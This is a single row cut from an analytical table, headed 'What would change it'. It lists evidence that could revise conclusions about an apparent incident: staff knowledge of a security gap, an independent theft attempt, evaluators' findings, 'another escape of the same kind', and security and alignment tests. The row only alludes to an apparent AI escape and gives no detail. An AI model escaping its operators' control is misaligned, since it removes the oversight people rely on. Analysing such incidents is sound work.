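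| What would change it | Proof that staff knew of the gap; an independent attempt at theft | The evaluators' findings; another escape of the same kind | Security and alignment tests before and after; the original schedule |
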